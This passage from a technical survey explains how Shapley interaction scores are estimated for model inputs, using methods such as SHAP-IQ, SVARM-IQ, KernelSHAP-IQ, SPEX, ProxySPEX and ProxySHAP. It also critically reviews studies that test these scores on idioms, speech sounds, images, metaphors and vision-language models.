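SHAP-IQ avoids this waste by rewriting each score as a sum over all masks:

SII(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T ∩ S|) · w(|T \ S|) · v(T)

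Here w is the weight that SII gives to a context of that size. Since the same outputs v(T) appear in the formula for every group, one model call can update all the scores. We draw a random mask, multiply the model's output on it by the sign and weight for each group, divide by the probability of drawing that mask, and average over many draws.

Suppose we draw the mask that keeps only "never" and "fails" from the film review, for which the model's output is 1. With three words, w is always 1/2. This mask contributes 0.5 to the score of the pair "never" and "fails", and −0.5 to each of the other two pairs because it keeps only one of their words. If we choose the mask's size at random and then a mask of that size, the probability of this draw is 1/12. Dividing the contributions by this probability gives estimates of 6, −6 and −6. Over many draws, the average estimates approach the true scores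 of 5.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ is unbiased. It works for any cardinal index, can update scores for only the groups we care about, and keeps the sum of the scores correct for STI and k-SII even while individual scores are inaccurate. Its weakness is that each draw changes an estimate by a multiple of the whole output, even if the group barely interacts, and the errors cancel only after many draws.

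### SVARM-IQ: sorting the masks first

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduce this noise by sorting masks into strata, which are classes of similar masks. For a pair, the class depends on which of the two features the mask keeps and how many other features it keeps. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a mask and call the model once.
2. For every group, find the one class that the mask belongs to and update that class's average output.
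3. At the end, combine the averages. For a pair under SII, take the average with both features, subtract the averages with only one of them, and add the average with neither. Do this for each number of other features, and average the results.

Each output still updates the estimate for every group, but variation between classes no longer adds noise. For example, if outputs rise steadily with the number of words kept, SHAP-IQ treats that rise as random variation, while SVARM-IQ compares averages from classes of known sizes. The same averages can also be used to compute SII, STI or any other cardinal index without further model calls.

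Kolpaczki and colleagues compared SVARM-IQ's scores with exact ones for an image of two dogs divided into 16 patches. SVARM-IQ used 5,000 model calls and the exact computation used 65,536, but the two explanations looked almost identical. This was one image and one run, but SVARM-IQ also had lower average errors than SHAP-IQ on language and image models with 14 to 16 features.

The drawback is the memory needed to store the averages. For groups of k out of n features, there are 2^k · C(n, k) · (n − k + 1) of them. With 20 features, that is 14,440 averages for pairs and 164,160 for triples. With 100 features, it is about 127 million for triples, and many of those averages would be based on few samples or none.

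### KernelSHAP-IQ: regression one order at a time

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by solving Lundberg and Lee's regression on a sample of masks. The same approach works for Faith-Shap, where Kolpaczki and colleagues found it more accurate than SVARM-IQ. Extending it to SII first required a regression that produces SII, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) found in *KernelSHAP-IQ*.

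Their method first estimates the Shapley values, subtracts the additive prediction from v, and fits the pair scores to the remainder. A pair affects the new prediction only when the mask keeps exactly one of its features, and the effect is to subtract half the pair's score. When the mask keeps only "never" from the film review, this step changes the prediction from 1, the word's Shapley value, to −1.5, its k-SII score.

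The second regression needs different weights. A mask that keeps t features gets a weight of 1/C(n − 4, t − 2) if t is between 2 and n − 2, and a very large weight otherwise. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the solution is SII for pairs when there are at least four features. For triples and larger groups, they rely on a conjecture that agreed with their numerical tests.

Regression often gives more accurate estimates for the same number of model calls, because it can use the pattern across all the outputs. KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the three sampling methods on models of bike rentals and house prices. On a sentiment classifier with 14 words, it matched SVARM-IQ for pairs and beat it for triples. But errors in the lower-order scores carry over to the higher orders, and the regressions become very large. For 100 features, a standard solution for triples requires a matrix with 161,700 rows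 and columns, taking up about 209 gigabytes.

A simpler variant, called "inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ", fits all interaction orders at once. It gives good estimates from few model calls, but its interaction scores do not converge to SII as the sample grows.

### Why triples are much harder than pairs

Thies and colleagues calculated in 2026 how noisy sample reuse, the approach behind SHAP-IQ, becomes as groups get larger. Suppose we draw m masks by first choosing a size at random, and no output is larger than M in absolute value. For a group of s ≥ 2 features, the variance of the estimated SII score is at most a constant times

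M² · n^(s−1) / m.

The variance bound grows with log n for single features, in proportion to n for pairs, and in proportion to n² for triples. A model that outputs 1 for every mask has no interactions, yet its estimates reach this order of variance, so the growth is not a weakness of the proof. SHAP-IQ avoids this case by first subtracting the output for the empty mask.

The noise comes largely from rare masks with large weights. With 20 features, SII gives a weight of 1/18 to a triple's discrete derivative when nothing else is present. The only mask that keeps just those three features has a 1/23,940 probability of being drawn. When it appears, we multiply its output by 23,940/18 = 1,330, compared with 210 for a pair.

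The table uses the exact formula behind the bound, with 20 features and outputs between −1 and 1. The last column shows how many masks guarantee a standard error of 0.05.

| Group | Chance of drawing exactly that group | Multiplier | Variance bound | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 in 420 | 21 | 7.6/m | 3,000 |
| Pair | 1 in 3,990 | 210 | 58/m | 23,000 |
| Triple | 1 in 23,940 | 1,330 | 395/m | 158,000 |

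With 100 features, pairs need about 89,000 masks and triples need 2.3 million in the worst case, though real models often need fewer. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ also evaluate all the smallest and largest masks when the budget is big enough, which removes the largest multipliers. Covering every mask that keeps or removes at most three features takes 2,702 calls with 20 features, but 333,502 with 100.

BII is easier to estimate because it gives every context the same weight. If we draw all masks with equal probability, each draw contributes the output times 2^s or −2^s, so the variance is at most 4^s · M²/m for any number of features. A standard error of 0.05 then takes at most 6,400 masks for pairs and 25,600 for triples. But BII's scores for larger groups can be too small to distinguish from an error of this size, so being easier to estimate does not make it the better index.

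### The shapiq library

Most of these methods are available in *shapiq*, an open-source Python library (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024). It includes seven algorithms for estimating interactions and another seven for Shapley values alone. It can also compute 20 indices and related quantities exactly for small games. For decision trees, it includes TreeSHAP-IQ, which uses the tree's structure to calculate interactions. A user supplies a value function and sets a maximum interaction order and a limit on model calls.

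The library also has a benchmark for testing new estimators, with 11 types of games. Some are used to explain predictions, and others to measure the value of training data or choose which models to combine. Muschalik and colleagues computed the exact scores for 2,042 versions of these games in advance, so researchers can measure an estimator's error without recomputing them. Common measures are the average squared error and the share of the ten strongest interactions that an estimator finds.

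Any such benchmark needs exact scores, so its games must be small or have a structure that makes exact computation feasible. An estimator that does well with 14 words may fail on a prompt with hundreds of sentences. Large tree models provide exact scores for more features, but Thies and colleagues acknowledge that these models may favor estimators that are also built from trees.

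## Finding interactions in inputs with hundreds of parts

SHAP-IQ and similar estimators keep a score for every group of parts up to the chosen size, which becomes impossible for long inputs. A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion groups of up to five words. Three newer algorithms search only for the groups with large interactions. SPEX chooses its masks so that methods for decoding noisy signals can recover these interactions from the model's outputs. ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP train a small model to reproduce the original model's outputs on masked inputs, then calculate the interactions from the small model's structure. Each algorithm assumes that the original model's behavior is simple in a particular way, and fails when it is not.

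### SPEX: letting coefficients collide

SPEX writes the value function as a weighted sum of parity functions and estimates the weights, which are called Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few of the 2^n coefficients are large and that most of these involve fewer than five features.

The film review shows how this helps. Suppose we try only four masks: no words, "fails", "never" with "impress", and all three words. The outputs are 0, −2, −1 and 3. On these masks, the parity function of "never" and "fails" has the values +1, −1, −1 and +1. The parity function of "fails" and "impress" has the same four values, so we cannot separate their coefficients. If we multiply the outputs by these signs and average, we get the sum of both coefficients: (0 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5, which is 1.375 + 0.125. The other six coefficients also merge into pairs, with sums of 0, −1 and −0.5.

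Engineers call this merging "aliasing" and usually try to prevent it. It is useful here because a sum with only one large coefficient is close to that coefficient. For example, most of the sum 1.5 comes from the coefficient of "never fails", which is 1.375.

For a long input of n words, SPEX draws b random masks and combines each subset of them into a new mask, which keeps a word if an odd number of the masks in the subset keep it. With b = 8 this gives 256 masks, and the 2^n coefficients are grouped into 256 sums, called bins. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, most of them will not share a bin with another large one.

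### Identifying the group from changes of sign

A bin's sum shows that some group has a large coefficient, but not which group. To identify the group, we flip one word in every mask, so that masks that kept the word now remove it and the others now keep it. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains the word.

| Word flipped | Outputs for the four masks | Sum in the bin |
|---|---|---|
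| none | 0, −2, −1, 3 | 1.5 |
| never | −1, 1, 2, −1 | −1.25 |
| fails | −2, 0, 3, −1 | −1.5 |
| impress | 2, −1, −1, 1 | 1.25 |

The sign changes for "never" and "fails" but not for "impress", so the large coefficient belongs to "never fails". If we undo the sign changes and average the four sums, the smaller coefficient cancels out and we get exactly 1.375.

Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 words. SPEX instead flips many words at once, and the sign changes if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words. It uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which words to flip. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that errors in it can be corrected. Each check bit records whether some set of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones.

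In SPEX, the message is a list of n bits that are 1 for the words in the group and 0 for the rest. The signs provide the check bits, but the message itself never arrives. SPEX therefore pretends that it received a message of all zeros and asks a standard decoder, the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, to correct it. The "errors" in the message are exactly the words in the group. A code that can correct t errors succeeds if

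(number of words in the group) + (number of wrong signs) ≤ t.

Kang and colleagues use t = 5, so SPEX can decode a group of three words with up to two wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct. A sum close to zero gives an unreliable sign, so SPEX also tries switching the least certain signs. It then checks that the decoded group belongs in that bin.

### Peeling off what is already known

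Some bins contain two large coefficients, and decoding these bins may fail. SPEX therefore runs the procedure with C = 3 independent sets of random masks, which sort the coefficients into bins differently. After decoding a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bins in all three. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which SPEX can decode in the next round. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no more groups.

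In the film review, for example, the masks that keep either no words or exactly two put the coefficients of "never fails" and "impress" in the same bin. The bin holds their sum, 1.375 − 0.625 = 0.75, which is far from both coefficients. But if we already know the 1.375 from the earlier masks, we can subtract it to get −0.625, the coefficient of "impress".

Kang and colleagues adapted this scheme from a 2014 algorithm whose original form failed on every problem they tried. They leave theoretical analysis of their version to future work, so the evidence that it works on language models is experimental.

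### How many masks SPEX needs

The number of masks is approximately

C · 2^b · t · log₂ n.

With C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this is about 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. The actual numbers are higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. For 100 features, the shortest suitable code has 40 check bits. SPEX needs one shift for each check bit, plus the unshifted masks, which makes 41 × 3 × 256 = 31,488. For 1,000 features, there are 55 check bits, which makes 56 × 3 × 256 = 43,008.

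An input ten times as long needs only 37% more model calls. At 10 milliseconds per call, 1,000 features take about seven minutes, and the calls can run in parallel because SPEX fixes all the masks in advance. But the number of calls grows this slowly only if b stays fixed. If longer inputs have more large coefficients, they also need more bins, and each increase of 1 in b doubles the number of masks. Reducing b to 4 would cut the number of masks for 100 features to 1,968, but each set would have only 16 bins, so collisions would be common.

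### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on HotpotQA, and on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. The features were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table shows the average R² on new random masks. The last column is for the best interaction index they could compute at that length, which was always Faith-Banzhaf.

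| Input | Features | SPEX | Best method with single scores | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
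| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beats the single-score methods in every row, so interactions account for some of the behavior of these models. But on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf is slightly better. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works on inputs where listing every pair or triple takes too long. Kang and colleagues suggest that a refined version should check the input's length and use LASSO on all the small groups when there are few enough to list.

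SPEX also leaves 45% of the variation unexplained on long DROP paragraphs, where it beats single scores by only 0.07. It finds an average of 150 nonzero coefficients in reviews of 32 to 63 words but only 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. The model is unlikely to process longer reviews in a simpler way, so SPEX is probably missing more of the smaller effects in them.

A second test measured whether a method can find the features that matter most. The researchers use the fitted function to predict which r features would change the output most if removed, then remove them and measure the real change. SPEX did about as well as indices of order 2 on short film reviews, and better on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 features. On longer inputs, it beat the single-score methods. Its computing time, excluding model calls, hardly grew with review length, while that of the other interaction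 methods rose steeply.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large language model. The same team, Butler and colleagues, reduced the number by also assuming that when a group of input parts has a large coefficient, some smaller groups within it usually do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large joint coefficient, some of the pairs and single words among them probably do too.

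They measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each group on the list, they find the share of its subsets with exactly one feature missing that are also listed, and then average these shares. In the film review, the five largest coefficients are those of "never fails", "impress", "never", the triple, and the constant (which ties with three others for fifth place). "Never fails" gets 1/2 because "never" is on the list but "fails" is not, and the triple gets 1/3 because only one of its three pairs is. The other three get 1, so the rate is 77%.

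Butler and colleagues found rates consistently above 80% on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They first ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the lists describe the models well. The rate was nearly 100% under a looser criterion, which requires only that we can build each group by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list.

The rate is high partly because a single feature gets a full score whenever the constant is on the list. A list dominated by single features will therefore look hierarchical regardless of its larger groups. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of groups with all their subsets on the list, which stays high but falls somewhat as the list gets longer. They did not measure hierarchy on HotpotQA or DROP, where a model might need several facts that have little effect separately.

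### Fitting trees and converting them

Hierarchy makes interactions easier to learn with decision trees, because a feature's single effect can lead the tree to its interactions. A tree grows greedily, splitting at each step on the feature that most reduces its error. In the film review with "impress" always removed, the output is 0 with neither "never" nor "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 1 with both. The tree splits on "never" first, because the average output is −1 without it and 0 with it. Splitting on "fails" first would not reduce the error, since the average is −0.5 with or without it. After the split on "never", "fails" lowers the output by 2 in one branch and raises it by 2 in the other, so the tree splits on "fails" next and captures the interaction.

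ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, with every mask equally likely, and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. Boosting adds many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 are enough to match the full set's R² on film reviews and captions.
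4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the original outputs, if that improves predictions for held-out masks.

The conversion works from the leaves upward. At each split, averaging the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of terms without the split feature. Subtracting the coefficients of the branch with the feature from those of the branch without it, then halving the result, gives the coefficients of terms that include the feature. In the example, the branch without "never" has a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "fails", and the branch with "never" has 0 and −1. The combined tree therefore has a constant of −0.5 and coefficients of −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1 for the pair. These coefficients are exact for the tree, but a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of them.

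### Savings and accuracy

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth as many model calls on film reviews and captioned images. Total time fell by less, about threefold for the small sentiment model and fivefold for the larger caption model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

Butler and colleagues then compared ProxySPEX with LASSO on four datasets: film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, while LASSO stopped, as we would expect if the extra masks were revealing interactions. In the removal test, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over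 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. With the same masks, SPEX beat LASSO in this test only on film reviews.

The tenfold saving may not hold at every length. The n log₂ n rule is a heuristic, and for 1,000 features its upper end is about 79,700 masks, more than the 43,008 that SPEX uses. A tree-based method may need far fewer masks than the rule gives, but these tests included no inputs that long.

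### Attention heads and training images

The features can also be parts of the model or training examples. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model as features, with accuracy on 120 history questions as the value function. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, which took about two and a half hours, and used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. A later overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), adds that such pruning can raise accuracy above the full model's, though 111 test questions on a single subject are limited evidence. Heads in early layers acted mostly independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers, mainly between heads of the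 same layer. The team also applied ProxySPEX to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using the results of 300,000 existing training runs that each left out half the images. For 60 test images, it identified both redundant and synergistic groups of training images. The team judged these groups by eye and acknowledges that its rule for finding synergy sometimes picks redundant images.

### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees

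ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits boosted trees to masked outputs. It then applies the leaf formula for SII, or its extension to other indices, directly to the trees, without computing Fourier coefficients. In the small tree for "never" and "fails", the pair's score is the sum of the leaf outputs, with the sign flipped for each leaf that keeps exactly one of the two words. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is the interaction of the two words when "impress" is absent.

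The computation visits every leaf once per group, so its time grows with the number of leaves rather than as 4^d. In tests on nine datasets, the extraction was from two to more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier method, except for some triples in very shallow trees. Most groups need no calculation because their features never share a path from the root to a leaf.

ProxySHAP's speed also helps it avoid a loss of accuracy. To keep its regression step manageable, the version of ProxySPEX in the shapiq library keeps only enough coefficients to cover 95% of their total squared size. Many small coefficients can add up in an interaction score, so discarding them introduces errors. When Thies and colleagues raised the limit toward 100%, ProxySPEX's scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's, but the computation took much longer. The difference in speed matters less when the model is slow, because both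 methods spend most of their time on model calls.

### Correcting the trees' mistakes

Even exact scores for the trees are wrong for the model if the trees imitate it poorly. Since interaction indices are linear, we can split the score of a group S into two parts:

score of S in v = score of S in the trees + score of S in (v − trees).

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly. It can estimate the second part by applying the method behind SHAP-IQ to the trees' errors on the masks it has already tried. These errors are usually much smaller than the model's outputs, so the estimates are less noisy than SHAP-IQ's. Adding this estimate makes the scores exact once we have tried all 2^n masks, whereas scores from the trees alone can still be inexact.

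The correction can still make scores worse overall, because its noise grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, it improved pair scores in games with up to 90 features when there were enough masks, but it made triple scores worse above 30 features even with many masks. Thies and colleagues advise using it mainly below 30 features. Above that, the number of masks should be much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 masks.

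ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to correct them. The trees' errors therefore depend on the masks, which violates an assumption of the proof about noise. However, splitting the masks into two sets gave worse results, apparently because each step then had less data.

### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with earlier estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules, captioned images and artificial games. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset and, where exact scores were available, measured squared error relative to the size of those scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by a factor of ten or more. It beat ProxySPEX with few masks and KernelSHAP-IQ with many.

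However, KernelSHAP-IQ was better at estimating pairwise interactions on several tables with about 30 features when given many masks. On some datasets, a plain regression on all pairs did better than the trees, which suggests that those models had few interactions among three or more features.

Tree settings also matter for long inputs. On two tables with 1,617 and 1,776 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 gave much better results than the default of 100 trees of depth 6. ProxySPEX did not improve with the same change. But these experiments ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings, without its usual search over settings, so the comparison somewhat understates what it can do.

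The results are weak evidence about long prompts, because the film reviews in the benchmark were very short and the inputs with over 1,000 features were tables explained by tree models. Low error in SII scores is also a different goal from high R². There is direct evidence that SPEX and ProxySPEX can predict a language model's output on inputs of several hundred words, but there is none for ProxySHAP.

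### How each method fails

| Method | Main assumption | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX | A few large Fourier coefficients, mostly for groups of up to five features | An AND of ten features |
| ProxySPEX | Large groups contain smaller groups that also matter | A parity function with no smaller effects |
| ProxySHAP | Trees can imitate the model, or there are enough masks to correct them | The same parity function in a long input |

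A parity function of three features is the easiest case for SPEX because it has only one nonzero coefficient, but it is nearly impossible for a tree to learn. No single feature or pair of features changes the average output, so the average gives no basis for splitting on the relevant features rather than irrelevant ones. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with a sum of ten parity functions, each on five random features, which boosted trees learned poorly.

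*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves how severe this can be even for an XOR of two features. With 100 features in total, a single greedy tree trained on up to about 7 million examples leaves at least half of the variation unexplained on average. The bound for ensembles of such trees is weaker. Real text probably contains few features that matter only in combination. In the film review, "never fails" is close to a parity effect, but "never" and "impress" also have effects of their own that a tree can use.

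An AND of ten features, by contrast, is as hierarchical as possible, but it spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients, most of them for groups too large for SPEX's code to decode reliably. It is also hard to observe, because only one in 1,024 masks keeps all ten features if every mask is equally likely. ProxySHAP first chooses how many features to keep, with all numbers equally likely, so one in 11 of its masks keeps all ten. Its default trees still cannot fully represent the effect, because a sum of trees of depth 6 contains no interactions among more than six features.

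Measuring R² on new masks detects many failures, but it can miss an interaction that only appears when all or nearly all parts are present. Suppose ten sentences each add 1 to the output, and having all ten adds a bonus of 5. An explanation that misses the bonus has an R² of about 0.99 over random masks, yet it predicts 10 for the full prompt when the true output is 15. So it is important to also compare the prediction with the model's output on the full input and on inputs with only one or two parts removed.

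Even an accurate list of interactions may be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades explanation methods on five tiers of evidence, from basic accuracy to predictions confirmed by new experiments. Sanchez and Yu rate SPEX, which Yu helped develop, as only partly meeting three tiers and not addressing the other two. They note that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets and that complex logical combinations of words are hard to interpret.

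## Evidence from phrases, speech and images

A high R² shows that interaction scores can predict how a model responds to masks. We can also check whether the scores follow structure we know independently of the model, such as grammar, idioms, speech sounds or the objects in a picture. For example, if two words belong to an idiom, a model that has learned the idiom should combine them differently from two ordinary neighboring words.

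### Two meanings of "compositional"

Researchers often use the word "compositional" to describe the results of such tests, but they use it in two ways. Linguists call a phrase compositional if a rule builds its meaning from its parts. Singhvi and colleagues point out that addition is one such rule, so they treat an interaction of zero as perfect compositionality and a large one as a sign that the model processes the phrase as a unit. Kang and colleagues instead use "compositional reasoning" when several parts of an image have a strong joint effect, so for them a large interaction counts in favor of compositionality.

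The table shows what we would expect from a sentiment model that reads phrases as people do.

| Phrase | Does a rule give its meaning? | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| "cheap and tasty" | Yes, roughly by adding | Near zero |
| "not good" | Yes, by reversing "good" | Large |
| "break a leg" | No | Large |

A large interaction between the words in an idiom shows that its meaning differs from the sum of the words' meanings. But this is also true of "not good", which follows a simple rule. We could tell the two cases apart by substituting other words. The effect of "not" should carry over to "not cheap" and "not loud", while whatever is special about "break a leg" should disappear in "break an arm".

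### Distance and grammar

In 2024, Singhvi and colleagues measured pairwise STI in two small language models on Wikipedia text. GPT-2 predicts the next token, while BERT fills in a missing token from the words on both sides. Both models output a probability for every token in their vocabulary, so each pair of words has thousands of interactions, one for each possible prediction. The researchers treat these as a vector and divide its length by the length of the output vector for the full text. The resulting score is never negative, so it cannot show whether two words reinforce or cancel each other. It may also depend on the choice to use probabilities instead of logits (the raw outputs).

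Distance had the clearest effect. Scores fell steadily as the two tokens moved farther apart and as the pair moved farther from the token being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text as a bag of words, an unordered collection whose effects simply add up.

The measurements don't establish that conclusion, because distant words may have smaller effects both separately and together. Suppose two nearby words change a prediction by 2 each and by 5 together, while two distant words change it by 0.2 each and by 0.5 together. The interaction falls from 1 to 0.1, but it is a fifth of the joint effect in both cases. To test the bag-of-words claim, we would need to compare each interaction with the separate effects of its words.

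To measure grammatical distance, the researchers used a parser, which links each word to the word it modifies, and counted the links between the two tokens. They compared only pairs that were equally far apart in the text and equally far from the predicted token. This control is sensible because grammatically close words are usually close in the sentence too.

This work began as a 2023 workshop paper, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, and its results have changed between versions. The latest version is Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. In the table, masked models are those like BERT, and autoregressive models are those like GPT-2.

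| Version | Grammar matters more in | Idioms raise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Masked models | More in autoregressive models |
| 2024 | BERT | Consistently in BERT, but in GPT-2 mainly over longer distances |
| 2025 | GPT-2 | In both models |

The 2025 version shortened the texts from 50 tokens to 20, but the paper does not discuss why the finding about grammar reversed. The new correlations are also tiny. In GPT-2, all 15 significant correlations between grammatical distance and interaction are negative, as expected, but range from −0.05 to −0.09. The largest explains less than 1% of the variation in the rankings, although the paper calls the relationship strong. In BERT, half of the ten significant correlations have the wrong sign. These results suggest at most that grammar slightly influences the scores, and they are a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of model.

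### Idioms and pieces of words

The evidence from idioms is better, because every version found stronger interactions within them in at least some conditions. Words that often appear together might interact just because the pairing is familiar, so in the 2024 and 2025 versions the researchers also compared idioms, such as "close call", with common phrases whose words keep their usual meanings, such as "near miss". In the 2025 results, both kinds of phrase had higher scores than average pairs, and idioms had the highest. Familiarity alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, though the words in idioms may also have larger separate effects.

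By contrast, Singhvi and colleagues found in 2024 that pieces of a single word interact less than average. They tested a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, in English, German and Turkish, and attribute the result to how easy the pieces are to guess. Supporting this explanation, interactions were stronger where the token was harder for the model to predict, especially within words.

This makes low scores a less reliable sign of additive meaning. A score may be low only because the rest of the text made the removed token easy to guess. Words in some idioms are just as easy to guess, so the scores for those idioms could understate how far their meanings differ from the sum of their words' meanings.

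We also don't know which rules a model uses on natural text. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations. Recovering known rules is stronger evidence than correlating with a parser's output, and the results show that the choice of method matters.

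### Speech sounds

The shape of the mouth during a vowel depends on the consonants around it, so a listener needs those consonants to identify the vowel. Consonants are easier to recognize in isolation. Singhvi and colleagues therefore expected a speech model to combine sounds less additively near vowels.

They tested Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, by replacing short stretches of sound with silence and measuring the interaction between consecutive stretches. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, interactions were stronger where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. The 2025 version used different software to locate the sounds, on 198 recordings totaling about 20 minutes. Consonants that leave the mouth more open, and so resemble vowels, also tended to have higher interaction scores. Exceptions included an unusually low score for "w" in 2024 and a very high one for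 "g" in 2025.

These results fit the prediction from phonetics, but loudness could produce a similar pattern. Vowels and vowel-like consonants are louder than sounds such as "p", so replacing them with silence changes the input more. The researchers could check this by using sounds from other recordings as replacements.

### Pixels near edges

The 2024 paper also tested image classifiers on 100 handwritten digits and 100 small photos. The researchers replaced pixels with the average color and mapped how strongly each pixel interacted with its neighbors. The maps resembled the original images, mainly because pixels near the edges of objects had the lowest interaction scores. Edge pixels interacted more with nearby pixels of the object than with nearby background pixels, but this difference disappeared at longer distances.

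Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a changed pixel near an edge blends in, while one in the middle of an object stands out. That is plausible, but they could have explained high scores at edges just as easily, since edges define an object's shape. The image test is therefore weaker than the speech test, where phonetics predicted the direction in advance.

One of their examples shows how a replacement can create an interaction. A classifier correctly identified a skunk, but changed its answer to "mouse" when either of two pixels alone was turned black, and back to "skunk" when both were. The researchers suspect that a single black pixel looked like an eye. The two pixels interact strongly, but only because masking added something to the photo. The 2025 version leaves out the image experiments.

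### Metaphors and extra information

*Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models handle metaphors. A metaphor describes one subject, the target, in terms of another, the source. For example, "The faculty meeting was a war" describes a discussion in terms of violence. The models had to decide whether a metaphorical sentence follows from a literal one or contradicts it. The researchers tried adding the source, the target and a written explanation of the correct answer to the prompt.

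The table shows F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for two of the five models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Added to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.632 | 0.903 |
| Source | 0.547 | 0.814 |
| Target | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| Explanation | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Source and target | 0.643 | 0.786 |
| Source and explanation | 0.803 | 0.794 |
| Target and explanation | 0.833 | 0.586 |
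| All three | 0.845 | 0.946 |

For Mistral, the explanation alone adds 0.207, while the largest interaction is only about 0.05 in size. This is unsurprising because an explanation of why one sentence follows from another gives away much of the answer. The paper states that explanations improved F1 in every setting, but in its results, adding only the explanation lowered F1 in six of ten.

Sengupta and colleagues analyzed interactions only in the two smallest models, to save computation. However, the F1 scores they report for Llama 70B give a Möbius coefficient of 0.333 for all three additions, a much larger interaction than any in Mistral. The coefficient is this large because every smaller combination lowers the score and the full set raises it. This pattern may come from the prompt's wording rather than from the model needing all three additions to understand a metaphor. The published prompt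 includes an instruction to expect all three in a fixed order. If the researchers kept this wording when they left something out, the mismatch may have lowered the model's scores.

They also report that the best result included the source or target in 70% of their experiments, and take this as evidence that such information helps. However, six of the eight combinations include at least one of the two, so the best combination would include one of them 75% of the time even if the additions made no difference.

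For single examples, the researchers divided the sentences into phrases, which gave at most 12 features and 4,096 masks. In the example about the faculty meeting, "a war" and its source, conflict, both had high Shapley values. From this and one other example, Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the model reasons about metaphors much as people do. Two correct predictions are too few to support that, and the models sampled their answers at random, which adds noise to the scores. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that surface features matter more than deep understanding in this kind of task. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to compare each metaphor with a similarly worded literal sentence.

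### Matching pictures with captions

The best evidence that scores for pairs of input parts predict behavior better than scores for single parts comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a method for models of this kind that scores each word, each image patch and each pair of them.

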